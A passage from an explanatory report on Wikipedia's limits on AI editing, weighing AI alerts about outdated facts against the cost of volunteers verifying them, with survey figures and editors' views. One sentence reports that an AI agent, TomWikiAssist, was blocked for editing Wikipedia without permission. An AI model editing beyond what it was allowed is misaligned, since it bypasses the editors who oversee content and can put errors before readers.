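Under the English rule, editors could use such a system to learn about the news but could not paste in its wording. Jimmy Wales likewise would not let AI edit directly, but thought agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, 2026, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*). He told AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Wikipedia had by then blocked one agent, TomWikiAssist,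 for editing without permission. Grokipedia, by contrast, let Grok both propose and approve updates.

Some evidence suggests that models are useful for this first step. Wiki Education surveyed students in seven classes each time they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students said it had helped, including with spotting recent information that an article lacked. These were the students' own ratings, and nobody measured how many of the suggestions were correct. But a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a student's time, and it reaches readers only if the student writes it into the article.

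### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

No study seems to have measured what share of Wikipedia's statements are out of date. The nearest figure is the contradiction rate of at least 3.3%, but it includes typing errors and conflicting definitions that were never correct or current, and it omits outdated statements that nothing else contradicts. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) cites a finding that more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improve in quality. That suggests widespread neglect, but it doesn't show how many articles are out of date, because an article on a medieval battle can stay correct for years without an edit and a well-written biography can be wrong the day after an election. Reddy and colleagues say that less popular pages take especially long to be updated after news breaks.

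Volunteers cannot check everything. Semnani and colleagues' sample implies that English Wikipedia contains between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradicted facts. Even the lower number is more than 300 for each of the roughly 120,000 volunteers Logan and colleagues reported. Reeves and Simperl point out that experienced editors already spend much of their time on administration and quality control.

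A model can either reduce this work or add to it. An editor using CLAIRE's flags would have to investigate about two facts to find one that another article contradicts, compared with about 30 if the editor picked facts at random. But Wiki Education concluded that its staff would need far more time to verify AI-written articles than to research and write the articles themselves. An editor who wrongly trusts a new AI-written sentence also adds an error to the encyclopedia, whereas one who ignores a correct warning leaves the article as it was.

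The ban therefore has little downside when the update is small. Once an editor knows that Pell has become mayor and has read the report, changing the sentence takes a minute, and a model would save almost none of it. The downside is greater for large jobs, such as translating a long article or rewriting one that is ten years out of date. As Korean Wikipedia's experience shows, it is also greater for language editions with few volunteers, where the choice may be between an AI-assisted article and none.

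Automatic updates could help neglected pages most, but they are also riskiest there. Few people watch these pages, so a false update could stay up for years. Ross warned that even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation, because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly. Sending an alert to one editor who knows Carrowby would avoid much of that risk, but alerts would not help a page that no editor is willing to take on.
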